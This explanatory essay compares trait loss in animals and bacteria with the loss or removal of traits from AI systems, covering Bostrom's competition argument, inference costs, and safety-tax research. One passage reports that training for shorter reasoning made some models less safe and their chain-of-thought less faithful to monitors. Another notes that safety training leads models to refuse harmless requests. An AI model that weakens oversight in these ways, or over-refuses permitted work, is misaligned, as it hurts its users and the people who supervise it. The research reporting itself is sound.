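# How trait loss in living things differs from the removal of traits from AI systems

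## Why is trait loss in animals used to predict what AI systems will lose?

Trait loss is the disappearance, over generations, of a structure or capacity that an organism's ancestors had. Cave animals, for instance, tend to lose their eyes or pigment. Biologists call this regressive evolution and consider it ordinary. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) repeats an estimate that such losses outnumber evolutionary gains by about ten to one.

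Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence expect AI systems to lose traits as animals have. A trait here is any lasting capacity or disposition of an organism or an AI system. Biologists study traits such as eyesight and flight, while these writers have in mind consciousness, play, or restraint in dealing with people. All of these traits may use resources, or cause missed opportunities, without an equal benefit to the organism or system that has them. The writers worry that competition between AI systems will eliminate such traits even if people would have liked to keep them. This reasoning predates today's language models, and its best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

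### Bostrom's argument

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that evolution's past progress from simple replicators to conscious minds is weak evidence that it will keep leading somewhere good. Observers can exist only on planets where evolution went well, so they would see a history of progress even if life on 99.9 percent of planets died out before producing any observers. The trend could also reverse, even though it has held until now.

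Bostrom starts from the truism that the kinds that reproduce fastest make up a growing share of a population. Much of what people value takes time and resources, and his examples include humor, love, games, art, dancing and friendship. Humans have a taste for these things because it was adaptive in the past, but it may not be adaptive in an economy of artificial minds. If it isn't, variants without the taste will out-reproduce those with it until the taste disappears or survives only in a shrinking minority. Intelligence need not decline in the process, and Bostrom considers only scenarios in which technology and organisation become more complex.

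Bostrom describes two possible outcomes, both starting with uploads, which are computer emulations of scanned human brains. In the first, uploads start renting abilities from specialists, because a certified module can do arithmetic, or even run their personal lives, better than they can. An upload who insists on doing everything alone, like someone who grows their own vegetables, loses ground to more efficient competitors. If the outsourcing goes far enough, only modules and vast assemblies of modules remain, with no complete minds and possibly nobody who feels anything. Bostrom admits that abilities might work best in human-sized bundles, which would stop the process, but he sees no good reason to count on it. In the second outcome, the workers remain conscious, but the fittest way of life is constant drudgery.

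A rich civilisation could presumably tolerate some waste, but Bostrom doubts that it would stay rich per person. Humans breed slowly, which has let economic growth outpace population growth. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double every few days until the average income covered little beyond survival. Bostrom also doubts that play would persist as a display, in the way the peacock's tail persists because only a fit bird can carry one. Many displays serve sexual selection, and uploads would reproduce without sex. An auditor could inspect a mind directly, using fewer resources than the mind would need to advertise itself. And some displays, such as the ceremonial destruction of wealth, have little value in themselves.

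Bostrom does not claim that this will happen, and he sees no strong reason for or against the assumption that the future will reward such minds. If it does, he proposes changing the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing. He thinks only a world order with a single decision-making power at the top could sustain such a change, since any lesser power that favoured leisure would fall behind its rivals. Ten years later he restated the reasoning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, artificial minds may in the long run lack consciousness or valuable experiences if these are not the most effective way for them to earn wages.

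The economist Robin Hanson (1994) had already described a similar world in *If Uploads Come First*, and said more about who does the choosing. Copies of a few capable people who will work for very little come to fill most jobs, and they drop any "frills" that do not raise long-run productivity enough to justify keeping them. Lenders speed this up by seeking out such people. In a later passage, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?*, Hanson describes investors making trillions of copies of a few dozen humans and then selecting among trillions of ways to tweak each one. The economist Bryan Caplan thought Hanson had not followed his own logic far enough, and asked on Econlib (2016) why investors would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life.

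### What the biological cases support

Some writers have compared AI systems with known cases of trait loss in living things, though Bostrom's paper does not mention blind fish. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compared AIs with no respect for human life and property to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that became shorter and shorter in the laboratory because short strands copied faster than long ones.

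Such cases support one step of the argument, that a lineage can lose a trait that takes a lot of resources to maintain and still do well without it. Some cave populations of the Mexican tetra, a small river fish, have no working eyes. Wright, Steadman and Witt report in *Predictable evolution toward flightlessness in volant island birds* (2016) that more than 1,000 lineages of island birds have independently lost flight, along with nearly all of their energy-intensive flight muscle. In planthoppers, a group of sap-sucking insects, Michalik, Franco and colleagues found bacteria with genomes of barely 50,000 DNA letters, about a third of what their ancestor had (*Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, 2026).

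These cases don't show whether consciousness or play burdens an AI system. A list of losses also makes trait loss look more common than it is. Wright and colleagues note that tens of thousands of island bird populations still fly, since birds lose flight only where predators are extremely scarce and they can feed without flying. Flight muscle takes a lot of energy in the populations that still fly too, but the benefits of flight outweigh it.

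### How an organism loses a trait

Losses of this kind begin with mutation, an error in the copying of DNA. A random change to a gene that helps build an eye is much more likely to damage it than to improve it. In a sunlit river, half-blind fish leave few descendants, so the damaged gene disappears. Damaged copies can spread in a dark cave because poor sight doesn't reduce the number of descendants a fish leaves there.

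Selection spreads damaged eye genes if having eyes puts a fish at a disadvantage. Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants leave more copies than others, and in a cave with little food, a fish that uses no energy on a retina has an advantage. If eyes are merely useless, the same damaged genes can spread through drift, which is change due to chance in which variants leave copies, with no consistent direction.

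*Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* (Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues, 2015) gives a rule of thumb for whether selection or drift determines a variant's fate. The effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals that breed) is multiplied by the selection coefficient, which is the proportional advantage that the variant gives its carriers. Selection determines the variant's fate if the product is above one, and drift does if it is below. Culver and colleagues cite an effective population of about 200 for the fish of one Mexican cave. An advantage of 0.005, or half a percent, gives a product of about one there, but in an effective population of a million, selection would determine the fate of a variant with the same advantage.

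Caves are rarely sealed, however, and newcomers bring working eyes with them. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, modelled a cave that sighted fish keep entering. In each generation the frequency of a blindness variant rises through selection, falls back through immigration and rises a little through new mutations. Without selection it settles at

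(mQ(1 − u) + u) / (m(1 − u) + u)

where m is the share of adults that come from the surface, Q is the variant's frequency on the surface, and u is the mutation rate. With values that the paper uses for illustration (m and Q both 0.01, u one in a million) the result is about 1 percent, so the cave stays sighted. For the Mexican tetra, Cartwright and colleagues estimate that blindness needed an advantage of at least 0.005 and perhaps as much as 0.5. A completely isolated cave is another matter, since mutation alone would get there eventually.

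Biologists have argued for decades over whether selection or drift caused cave animals to lose their eyes. Rétaux and Casane (2013), in *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, concluded that the two acted together, and ten years later Culver and colleagues also think this is the most likely explanation.

The mixture of causes matters for any forecast about AI because Bostrom's argument relies on resource use and competition, and the most extreme losses in nature seem to owe less to either. Some bacteria that live freely in nutrient-poor seawater have probably shed genes because a small genome takes fewer resources to maintain. Bacteria that live inside insects have far smaller genomes, which Martínez-Cano and colleagues attribute mostly to chance, though selection may have helped at the start. *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution* describes a ratchet in which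 genes that are inessential inside a host break one after another, and the bacteria are too isolated to replace them with genes from other microbes.

*Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic ocean bacterium, is a closer match for Bostrom's outsourcing uploads. Sunlight can produce toxic levels of hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and *Prochlorococcus* lacks the gene for breaking it down, so it depends on neighbouring microbes to remove it. According to the Black Queen Hypothesis, which Martínez-Cano and colleagues review, a microbe benefits from losing a resource-intensive function as long as enough neighbours still perform it. The hypothesis also holds that this benefit disappears once the function becomes too scarce, which limits how far the loss can spread.

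### How a language model gets its traits

A language model's behavior depends on its input text and its weights, not on genes. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model's neural network turns input into output. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the network predicts each next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, and after every batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The model learns grammar, arithmetic and how to imitate a writer's mood this way, without anyone specifying them. Post-training then shapes conduct and skills. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and reinforce the answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Habits such as declining dangerous requests come mostly from this stage.

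Developers can keep changing a model after its initial training. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Distillation trains one model, often a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of another. Pruning deletes weights or whole parts of a network, usually with some retraining afterwards. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge or ability.

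Any of these methods can make a trait disappear, whether or not anybody wanted it gone. Loss is the disappearance of a trait that nobody set out to remove, and it is the only kind of disappearance that evolution in the wild produces. Removal is the deliberate elimination of a trait by a designer. If a company distils a large model into a cheap one for writing software, and the cheap one turns out to have no sense of humour, that is loss. If the company had trained the jokes out because customers complained, it would be removal.

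The loss of a trait can be described by its speed, its completeness (how little of the trait remains) and its permanence (how hard the trait would be to restore), which can vary independently. According to *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail*, a bird on an Indian Ocean atoll lost flight in less than 130,000 years, which is fast for a bird. Cavefish embryos still begin to form an eye, which then degenerates, so the loss is less complete than it appears in the adult fish. Wright and colleagues call the loss of flight irreversible, but a developer can restore a trait deleted from an AI system by loading the old weights, if they were kept.

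### Where organisms and AI systems differ

Trait loss in animals can help predict what AI systems will lose only to the extent that the same mechanism causes both losses. Wings and software can both use a lot of energy, and if that is why birds lose wings, flightless birds are some evidence about which abilities software will lose. Drift is harder to apply to AI because it needs a steady supply of copying errors, which would make a useless eye decay. A stored file of weights acquires almost no such errors, so a useless ability can stay in it indefinitely.

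Four differences affect how much of the biology applies to AI systems. First, developers can remove a trait on purpose, whereas a population of fish can lose one only after a mutation happens to break it. Second, training can shift billions of weights together towards a chosen target, without waiting for mutations. Third, copies of a model are exact. Bostrom expected the same of uploaded minds, which could check each copy against the original before running it, but he warned that new variants would still arise when minds learn, add capacities or recombine their modules. Fourth, firms decide which models to keep, sell or retire, based partly on forecasts of what customers will want, and whether this is natural selection is disputed. Forecasts alone could also change when a trait is lost, since Bostrom observed that competitors who expect a costly activity to ruin them may cut back on it before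 any rival has overtaken them.

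## What does it cost an AI system to keep a trait?

Vision takes about 15 percent of the resting metabolism of a one-gram Mexican tetra. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, based this figure on the oxygen used by the eyes and the optic tectum, a brain region that processes sight, in fish that still have both. The share falls to 5 percent in an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body. Culver and colleagues point out that the embryo of a blind fish still starts to build eyes, so the fish probably saves energy mainly by not having to maintain them.

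Activity uses energy too. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), the same three biologists found that cavefish, which no longer raise their metabolism during the day, use 27 percent less energy than surface fish.

Living things don't always lose traits that use a lot of energy. The electric fish *Eigenmannia* senses its surroundings with an electric field that can take up a quarter of its energy budget. According to *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes*, a cave-dwelling population produces stronger fields on average than its neighbours on the surface. The paper concludes that the cave fish have enough food and probably lost their eyes for reasons other than saving energy.

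A fish uses energy both to maintain a tissue and to be active, but it is hard to attribute any of the energy used to run a language model to a trait that the model isn't using.

### The cost of an unused trait

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A dense network uses all of its weights for every token, and each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the number of operations per token at roughly

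2N + 2LTd

where N is approximately the number of weights, L the number of layers in the network, T the length of the text in tokens and d the width of each layer. The second term is small unless the text is long. A model with 70 billion weights therefore performs about 140 billion operations per token, whether it is telling a joke or filling in a tax form.

The chip must also read the weights from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out the chip time per token in the simplest case, a dense model on a single chip with short texts. It is the larger of

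pN / (bB) and 2N / C

where p is the number of bytes per weight, b the number of requests that the chip handles at once, B the speed at which it reads memory and C the number of operations it performs per second. Both quantities grow in proportion to N, and neither depends on what the model can do. If a developer trains a model to stop joking and leaves its size alone, each token costs as much as before.

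Replacing a model with a smaller one saves money. Erdil cites 2024 prices from one provider of about 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B and 20 cents for Llama 3 8B, which has about a ninth as many weights. This gives developers good reason to shrink a model, and doing so may also remove traits that nobody targeted.

Deleting only the weights behind an unwanted trait is difficult because traits rarely have weights of their own. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that large language models store information about more moderately famous people than they have neurons, the units that make up each layer. They explain this with superposition, in which a network represents each feature (a property such as "plural", or a particular person) as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. This lets a network represent more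 features than it has neurons, much as five arrows on a flat sheet of paper can point in clearly different directions even though only two lines can cross at right angles. The overlap does little harm as long as the network seldom uses two of the features at once.

An unused trait does take up some of this shared space, which matters more in a small model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) shows how a toy network is affected by weight decay, a common training setting that pulls every weight towards zero. When the pull was weak, the network represented nearly all the features in its data, with a lot of overlap, but when it was strong, the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. Weight decay is probably the closest thing in AI training to the upkeep of an eye, although the developer chooses its strength, and the toy network lacks most of the machinery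 of a real language model.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Many parallel blocks, called experts, replace parts of the network, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer that uses four of its 128 experts per token. The other 124 perform no computation for that token, but *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes that they must still be held in memory. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Mixtral 8x7B, an early model of this kind, needs as much memory as a 47-billion-weight model but only as much computation as a 13-billion-weight one.

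An idle expert therefore takes few resources to keep, although the saving per token is smaller when a chip processes many tokens together. The tokens may all need different experts, and *MoE-Spec* (2026) notes that the chip then has to load nearly every expert. An expert also doesn't necessarily correspond to a trait, because training determines how the router divides the work.

### Long reasoning

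Traits that make a model write more use more computation, because every extra token requires another pass through the network. The best-studied case is the chain of thought, the steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. It improves results in mathematics and programming. *Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) notes that users often prefer models that reason this way, but also reports that some models, especially small ones, write thousands of tokens to add 2 and 3. DeepSeek-R1 took 42 seconds to decide whether 0.9 is larger than 0.11. At OpenAI's price of $60 per million tokens for o1, 2,000 unnecessary tokens cost 12 cents, and the delay alone rules out uses such as driving a car. At least one simulated market has charged AI agents by the token, which puts wordy agents at a direct disadvantage.

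A model can often do without much of its reasoning text. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted all the steps classed as inefficient and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and test. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Chain of Draft, in which the model writes only a few words per step, uses as little as 7.6 percent of the usual tokens.

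Developers can build this economy into the weights with reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same problem, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer earns points, and in one widely used method it also earns a length bonus proportional to

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where "shortest" and "longest" refer to the answers in that group. The shortest correct answer gets +0.5 and the longest gets −0.5. This score rewards correctness and brevity, and nothing in it protects whatever else the longer text contributed.

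In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses by comparing models trained to give shorter outputs with the originals under identical conditions. They gave each model 400 harmful requests and counted the safe responses. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the share of safe responses fell from 68.8 to 58.8 percent after training with L1, a method that rewards the model for hitting a target length. The same training raised accuracy on a set of exam questions in 29 languages from 65.9 to 68.2 percent, so a developer who checked only the exam would have concluded that the model had become cheaper to run and slightly better.

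Shortening doesn't always have this effect. Zeng and colleagues also tried their own method, which takes safety into account during training. It left Qwen3-8B at 65.0 percent and raised another 8-billion-weight model from 71.5 to 82.2 percent. But it shortened the reasoning less than L1 did, which may explain part of the difference.

Written reasoning also lets people check how a model arrived at an answer. The provider pays for the extra tokens, while much of this benefit goes to whoever supervises the model. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, applied three shortening methods to three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, some of them at several target lengths, which gave 15 cases. They first measured faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning helps an observer to predict the model's answer to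 a similar question. If the observer is right with frequency a₀ without the reasoning and a₁ with it, the score is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

or the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning delivers. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. In one model, Olmo3-7B, L1 cut the reasoning by about 70 percent and the score dropped from 38.4 percent to around 21. Yet Qwen3-8B improved from 29.8 to 33.1 percent after a cut of 65 percent, so brevity can't be the whole explanation.

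Most of the decline came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. The original Olmo model's answers on diabetes cases depended almost entirely on the patient's glucose level, and its reasoning listed glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the L1 training, its answers to the same borderline case varied, but its reasoning still listed glucose. An observer can't use an explanation of any length to predict answers that change between attempts.

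Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect when an improper influence, such as a hint about the user's political views, has changed the answer. It mostly still could, except under very heavy compression. Mentioning such an influence may take only a sentence, so there is less to gain by cutting it.

The training in these experiments was meant to shorten the models' output, but it also unintentionally made some models' responses less safe and less consistent. The size of this effect in a leading commercial model is hard to predict, because all of these models are small by commercial standards and the same method harmed some but not others.

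### What safety training costs

Restraint uses few tokens, since a refusal can be a single sentence. Its main drawback is that training a model to refuse can damage its other abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists translation, reading comprehension and general question answering among the abilities that earlier studies found to suffer.

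Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the damage in s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They trained it separately on two datasets, each pairing 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, for five passes. The DirectRefusal responses consist of a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while the SafeChain responses contain long reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics, science and 1,000 other harmful questions.

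Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the exercise with a 7-billion-weight relative of that model. They suspected that the wording of the examples caused much of the harm, because people or other models had written them in a style unlike the model's own. So they also trained the model on examples it had rephrased in its own words. The two studies used different reasoning tests, so the scores are comparable only within each study.

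| Study | Safety examples | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | None | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| | DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| | SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | None | 57.8 | 55.1 |
| | DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 1.2 |
| | DirectRefusal, rephrased | 48.7 | 1.9 |
| | STAR-1 | 40.7 | 17.1 |
| | STAR-1, rephrased | 44.1 | 4.8 |
| | R1-ACT | 21.1 | 40.0 |
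| | R1-ACT, rephrased | 42.3 | 39.9 |

Rephrasing the DirectRefusal examples cut the loss of reasoning accuracy from 39 points to 9, with almost no change in harmful answers. Most of that loss therefore came from the way the model learned to refuse, rather than from refusing itself. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to elicit refusals. But rephrasing the STAR-1 examples helped much less, and accuracy still fell by at least 9 points in every case.

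Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, say they can eliminate the loss altogether. They define the safety tax as the drop in average reasoning score that safety training causes, or zero if there is no drop. At each training step, their method calculates the change in the weights that would most improve safety (s) and the change that would most improve reasoning (r). The two conflict if their inner product s·r is negative, which means that they point in partly opposite directions. In that case the method replaces s with

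s − (s·r / ‖r‖²) r

which removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models of 1.5 to 671 billion weights. The mathematical guarantee is approximate and holds for small steps. It also covers only the abilities that the developer's reasoning problems exercise, so a sense of humour would get no protection unless someone had thought to include it.

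If developers really can bring the tax close to zero, competition gives them less reason to drop restraint than the first results suggested. Repeating the training for each new model costs little at this scale. Huang and colleagues needed ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips, which would cost less than five dollars at the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumes for a slightly older chip. Writing the examples and testing the result surely cost far more.

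Keeping a trait can also drive away customers, a loss that computing bills don't include. Sun and colleagues note that safety training tends to make models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and a customer who meets too many refusals can switch to a competitor.

### The smallest cost that makes a difference

A trait's cost can eliminate it only if the cost is large enough for selection, or a firm, to respond. As a rule of thumb, selection can overcome genetic drift only if the fitness cost is greater than roughly one divided by the effective population size.

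In bacteria this threshold is extremely low. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* estimates that a bacterium uses about 100 molecules of ATP, which carries energy in cells, to add one DNA letter, and some 10 billion to build the whole cell. The added letter is therefore a disadvantage of one in 100 million, which is just large enough for selection to act on in an effective population of 100 million. Larger organisms have bigger cells and smaller populations. Even with an effective population of a million, they would have to gain more than 10,000 useless letters before the energy used was enough for selection to remove those letters.

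Whether selection can act on a trait that lowers reproductive success by 0.1 percent depends on the effective population size. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists effective population sizes of about 100,000 for the house mouse and a million for a fruit fly, which give thresholds of 0.001 and 0.0001 percent. Selection would easily act on the trait in both. In the Mexican cave with an effective population of about 200, the threshold is 0.5 percent, so drift would determine whether the trait is lost. Vision uses well over 0.5 percent of a fish's energy, so selection would act against it even there, provided that a fish short of energy also leaves fewer descendants.

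A firm's threshold depends on money. Suppose that a company spends $100 million a year on computing and that some trait accounts for 0.1 percent of the bill. Removing it would save $100,000 a year, which may not pay for the engineers who would have to find the trait, remove it and check that nothing else broke. In general, removal pays when the trait's share of the bill exceeds

E / B

where E is the cost of the work and B is the bill over the period in which the saving lasts. If the work costs $500,000 and the saving lasts a year, the threshold is 0.5 percent, the same as in the cave. With a bill of $10 billion it would be 0.005 percent. These sums are only illustrations, but they show why a firm might put up with waste that selection would eliminate from a population of mice.

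The firm must also find out what it would lose by removing a trait. It can count tokens exactly, but it must estimate behaviour from samples. The safety test that Zeng and colleagues used had 400 questions, which gives a score near 70 percent a margin of error of between four and five percentage points. Measuring a rate near 50 percent to within a tenth of a point takes about a million answers. A firm can therefore measure a small saving much more easily than a small harm, and may remove a trait whose benefits were too small to measure.

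Automated optimisation would lower the threshold by reducing E. If software proposed changes to a model, tested them and kept the ones that saved money, each attempt might cost $1,000 in computing and take none of an engineer's time. On a $100 million bill, removing any trait that accounted for more than 0.001 percent of the total would then save money. This threshold is about the same as the one for mice.

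Something like this already exists for the length of reasoning. The length bonus compares answers only within their group, so the shortest correct answer gets the full +0.5 even if it is just a few tokens shorter than the longest. Nobody has to decide whether those few tokens matter. Chance differences in length act somewhat like drift, but they tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. The bonus puts no direct pressure on a trait that adds no tokens, however useless it is.

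## How fast does a trait disappear by evolution, and how fast by design?

A trait can become rarer in two ways. Individuals without it may leave more offspring than those with it, or individuals with it may produce offspring that lack it. An equation by the geneticist George Price separates these two effects, and it applies to AI systems as well as to living things.

### The Price equation

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the equation for a population that reproduces in steps. In slightly simpler notation, the change in a trait's average from one step to the next is

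Δz̄ = Cov(f / f̄, z) + Σ x′ (z′ − z)

where z is the amount of the trait in each type of individual, z̄ is its average, f is the type's fitness (the rate at which it reproduces) and f̄ is the average fitness. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if the types with more of the trait reproduce faster and negative if they reproduce more slowly. This part is the selection term. The rest is the transmission term. In it, z′ is the average amount of the trait among a type's offspring, and x′ is the type's share of the population after selection.

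For a trait that an individual either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0 and the average is the share that has it. Suppose that half the fish in a cave can see, and that the blind half leave 1 percent more offspring. The selection term is about −0.0025, so the sighted share falls from 50 to 49.75 percent in one generation. If mutation also blinds one in a million offspring of sighted parents, the transmission term is about −0.0000005, which is 5,000 times smaller than the selection term.

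In AI the proportions can be reversed. Suppose every AI assistant has a sense of humour until a vendor that serves 60 percent of users replaces its model with one that has none. The average across users falls from 1 to 0.4 in a single release. The selection term is zero because no vendor has gained or lost users, and the transmission term is −0.6. If a sixth of the vendor's users then switch to rival assistants that still have a sense of humour, selection raises the average to 0.5.

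A firm can remove a trait that its customers value, at least for a while. Mutation can damage a useful trait too, but usually only in a few individuals, which then leave fewer offspring. Harris notes that mutations to DNA are small and random, whereas advanced AI systems may design successors that have little in common with them after one generation. A human designer can make an equally large change.

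### How long selection takes

When most of the change comes from selection, the time it needs is easy to estimate. Take a variant that has lost the trait and whose carriers leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the others leave. The ratio of carriers to others grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. At 1 percent of the population this ratio is 1 to 99, and at 99 percent it is 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times as large. The number of generations in between is

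ln(9,801) / ln(1 + s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table converts this into time for an animal that breeds once a year and for bacteria that divide 6.6 times a day.

| Advantage of the loss variant | Generations from 1 to 99 percent | Annual animal | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 9,200 years | 3.8 years |
| 1% | 924 | 924 years | 140 days |
| 10% | 96 | 96 years | 15 days |
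| 50% | 23 | 23 years | 3.4 days |

These figures are for organisms with one copy of each gene. Fish and most other animals have two, and many broken genes have no visible effect unless both copies are broken. When the broken version of such a gene has a frequency of 1 percent, only one fish in 10,000 has two broken copies and benefits, so selection barely affects the frequency at first. With an advantage of 1 percent, the broken version would take nearly 11,000 generations to go from 1 to 99 percent, compared with 924 in organisms with one copy.

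The calculation also starts late. A new mutation exists in a single individual, and in a population of a million it takes about as long to get from there to 1 percent as from 1 to 99 percent. Most new variants never get that far, because their few carriers happen to die or leave no offspring. By a classic approximation of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, a new variant with a small advantage s survives this early stage with a probability of about 2s. The average wait for a mutation that does survive is then

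1 / (2sNu)

generations, where N is the number of gene copies in the population and u is the rate at which the mutation occurs. With 10,000 copies, a mutation rate of one in a million and an advantage of 1 percent, the wait is 5,000 generations, more than five times as long as the spread. Ten million bacteria would wait about five generations, which is less than a day.

Evolution can therefore remove a trait quickly if the advantage of losing it is large, if the variant is already present, or if the mutation happens often. Three well-documented losses illustrate these conditions.

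### Sticklebacks, crickets and bacteria

Threespine sticklebacks that live in the sea usually have more than 30 bony plates along each side. In lakes near the Pacific coast of North America, most have fewer than ten, all near the head. Loberg Lake in Alaska had low-plated sticklebacks until 1982, when the lake was poisoned to improve the fishing. Sea-run sticklebacks, which live in the ocean and breed in fresh water, colonised the lake within a few years.

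Bell, Aguirre and Buck caught sticklebacks there every year from 1990 to 2001, usually more than a thousand a year, and classified them by their plates (*Twelve Years of Contemporary Armor Evolution in a Threespine Stickleback Population*, 2004). Fully plated fish fell from 96 percent of the first sample, which had only 59 fish, to 39 percent in 1993 and 11 percent in 2001. Low-plated fish rose from none to 75 percent over the same period. A generation usually takes two years in this region, so the change took five or six generations. By 2017, 96 percent of the fish were low-plated (Aguirre, Reid and colleagues, *Freshwater Colonization, Adaptation, and Genomic Divergence in Threespine Stickleback*, 2022).

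The Loberg population didn't have to wait for a new mutation, because sea-run sticklebacks already carry the lake variants at low frequencies. They sometimes breed with lake fish, and their offspring take the variants back to the ocean. Aguirre and colleagues describe an experiment in which biologists released about 3,000 sea-run fish into each of two other emptied lakes, in 2009 and 2011. Among these founders, a variant that reduces plates had a frequency below 1 percent. By 2017 it had reached about 60 percent in one lake and 51 percent in the other. Even a starting frequency of half a percent would have meant 30 copies among 3,000 fish, which made the variant much less likely to be lost to an early accident.

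Its advantage also seems to have been very large. In a breeding experiment, fish with two lake copies of this gene survived at twice the rate of fish with two ocean copies. Aguirre and colleagues doubt that a single gene has so much effect. They think useful variants nearby on the same chromosome, which fish tend to inherit along with it, contribute to the advantage.

Male crickets on the Hawaiian island of Kauai lost their song almost as fast, but only after the right mutation appeared. A parasitic fly from North America finds singing males by ear and leaves larvae that burrow into them. According to *Temporal genomics in Hawaiian crickets reveals compensatory intragenomic coadaptation during adaptive evolution*, the fly and the crickets had lived together on Kauai for more than a decade before a silent type of male, called flatwing, appeared between 2001 and 2003. Flatwing males lack the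 wing structures that produce sound. Zuk, Rotenberry and Tinghitella (2006), in *Silent night*, reported that more than 90 percent of the males in one population had become silent. *Field cricket genome reveals the footprint of recent, abrupt adaptation* puts the spread at fewer than 20 generations, with three or four generations a year, while *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets* gives 20 to 30. By either estimate, flatwing spread in less time than the fly and the crickets had lived together before it appeared.

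Silence protects a male from the fly but makes it harder for him to find a mate. In *Genomic signatures of adaptation across a landscape of crickets*, Rayner, Yusuf and colleagues (2026) played recorded song at 11 sites on three islands, counted the flies that came, and estimated how much silence would improve a male's survival. They combined this with an earlier estimate that silent males have 61 percent of the mating success of singers. They estimated that silent males were on average 27 percent fitter than singers, although the estimates rest on several simplifying assumptions. Silent males had more than twice the fitness of singers at the site with the most dangerous flies, but 39 percent lower fitness at one site with almost no flies.

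The formula gives 39 generations for an advantage of 27 percent and 11 for the advantage at the worst site. The observed spread lies between these values. The comparison is rough because the flatwing gene is on the X chromosome and females carry it too, without any effect on singing.

The crickets also show how much a loss can depend on local conditions. Silent types have appeared on several islands through different mutations, but Rayner and colleagues note that they have rarely replaced singers completely. According to *Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal*, Hawaiian females are much less demanding about courtship than females elsewhere, which may have made the loss easier.

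In an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski started in 1988, twelve populations of *E. coli* live on glucose. Every day researchers move one hundredth of each culture to a fresh flask, where the bacteria double about 6.6 times to regain their numbers. All twelve populations lost the ability to feed on another sugar, ribose, within 2,000 generations, or about 300 days (Cooper, Schneider and colleagues, 2001, *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations*). The researchers isolated seven mutants that could no longer use ribose, grew them in competition with their ancestor, and found that the mutants were only 1 to 2 percent fitter.

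An advantage of this size takes a variant from 1 to 99 percent of a population in roughly 460 to 920 generations. Mutation alone would bring the loss to the first 1 percent in 200 generations, because the mutation rate was unusually high, at about 5 in 100,000 per cell generation. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* attributes this rate to a transposable element, a piece of DNA that can move around the genome, next to the ribose genes. Without selection, though, the loss would have taken about 92,000 generations, or 38 years, to reach 99 percent.

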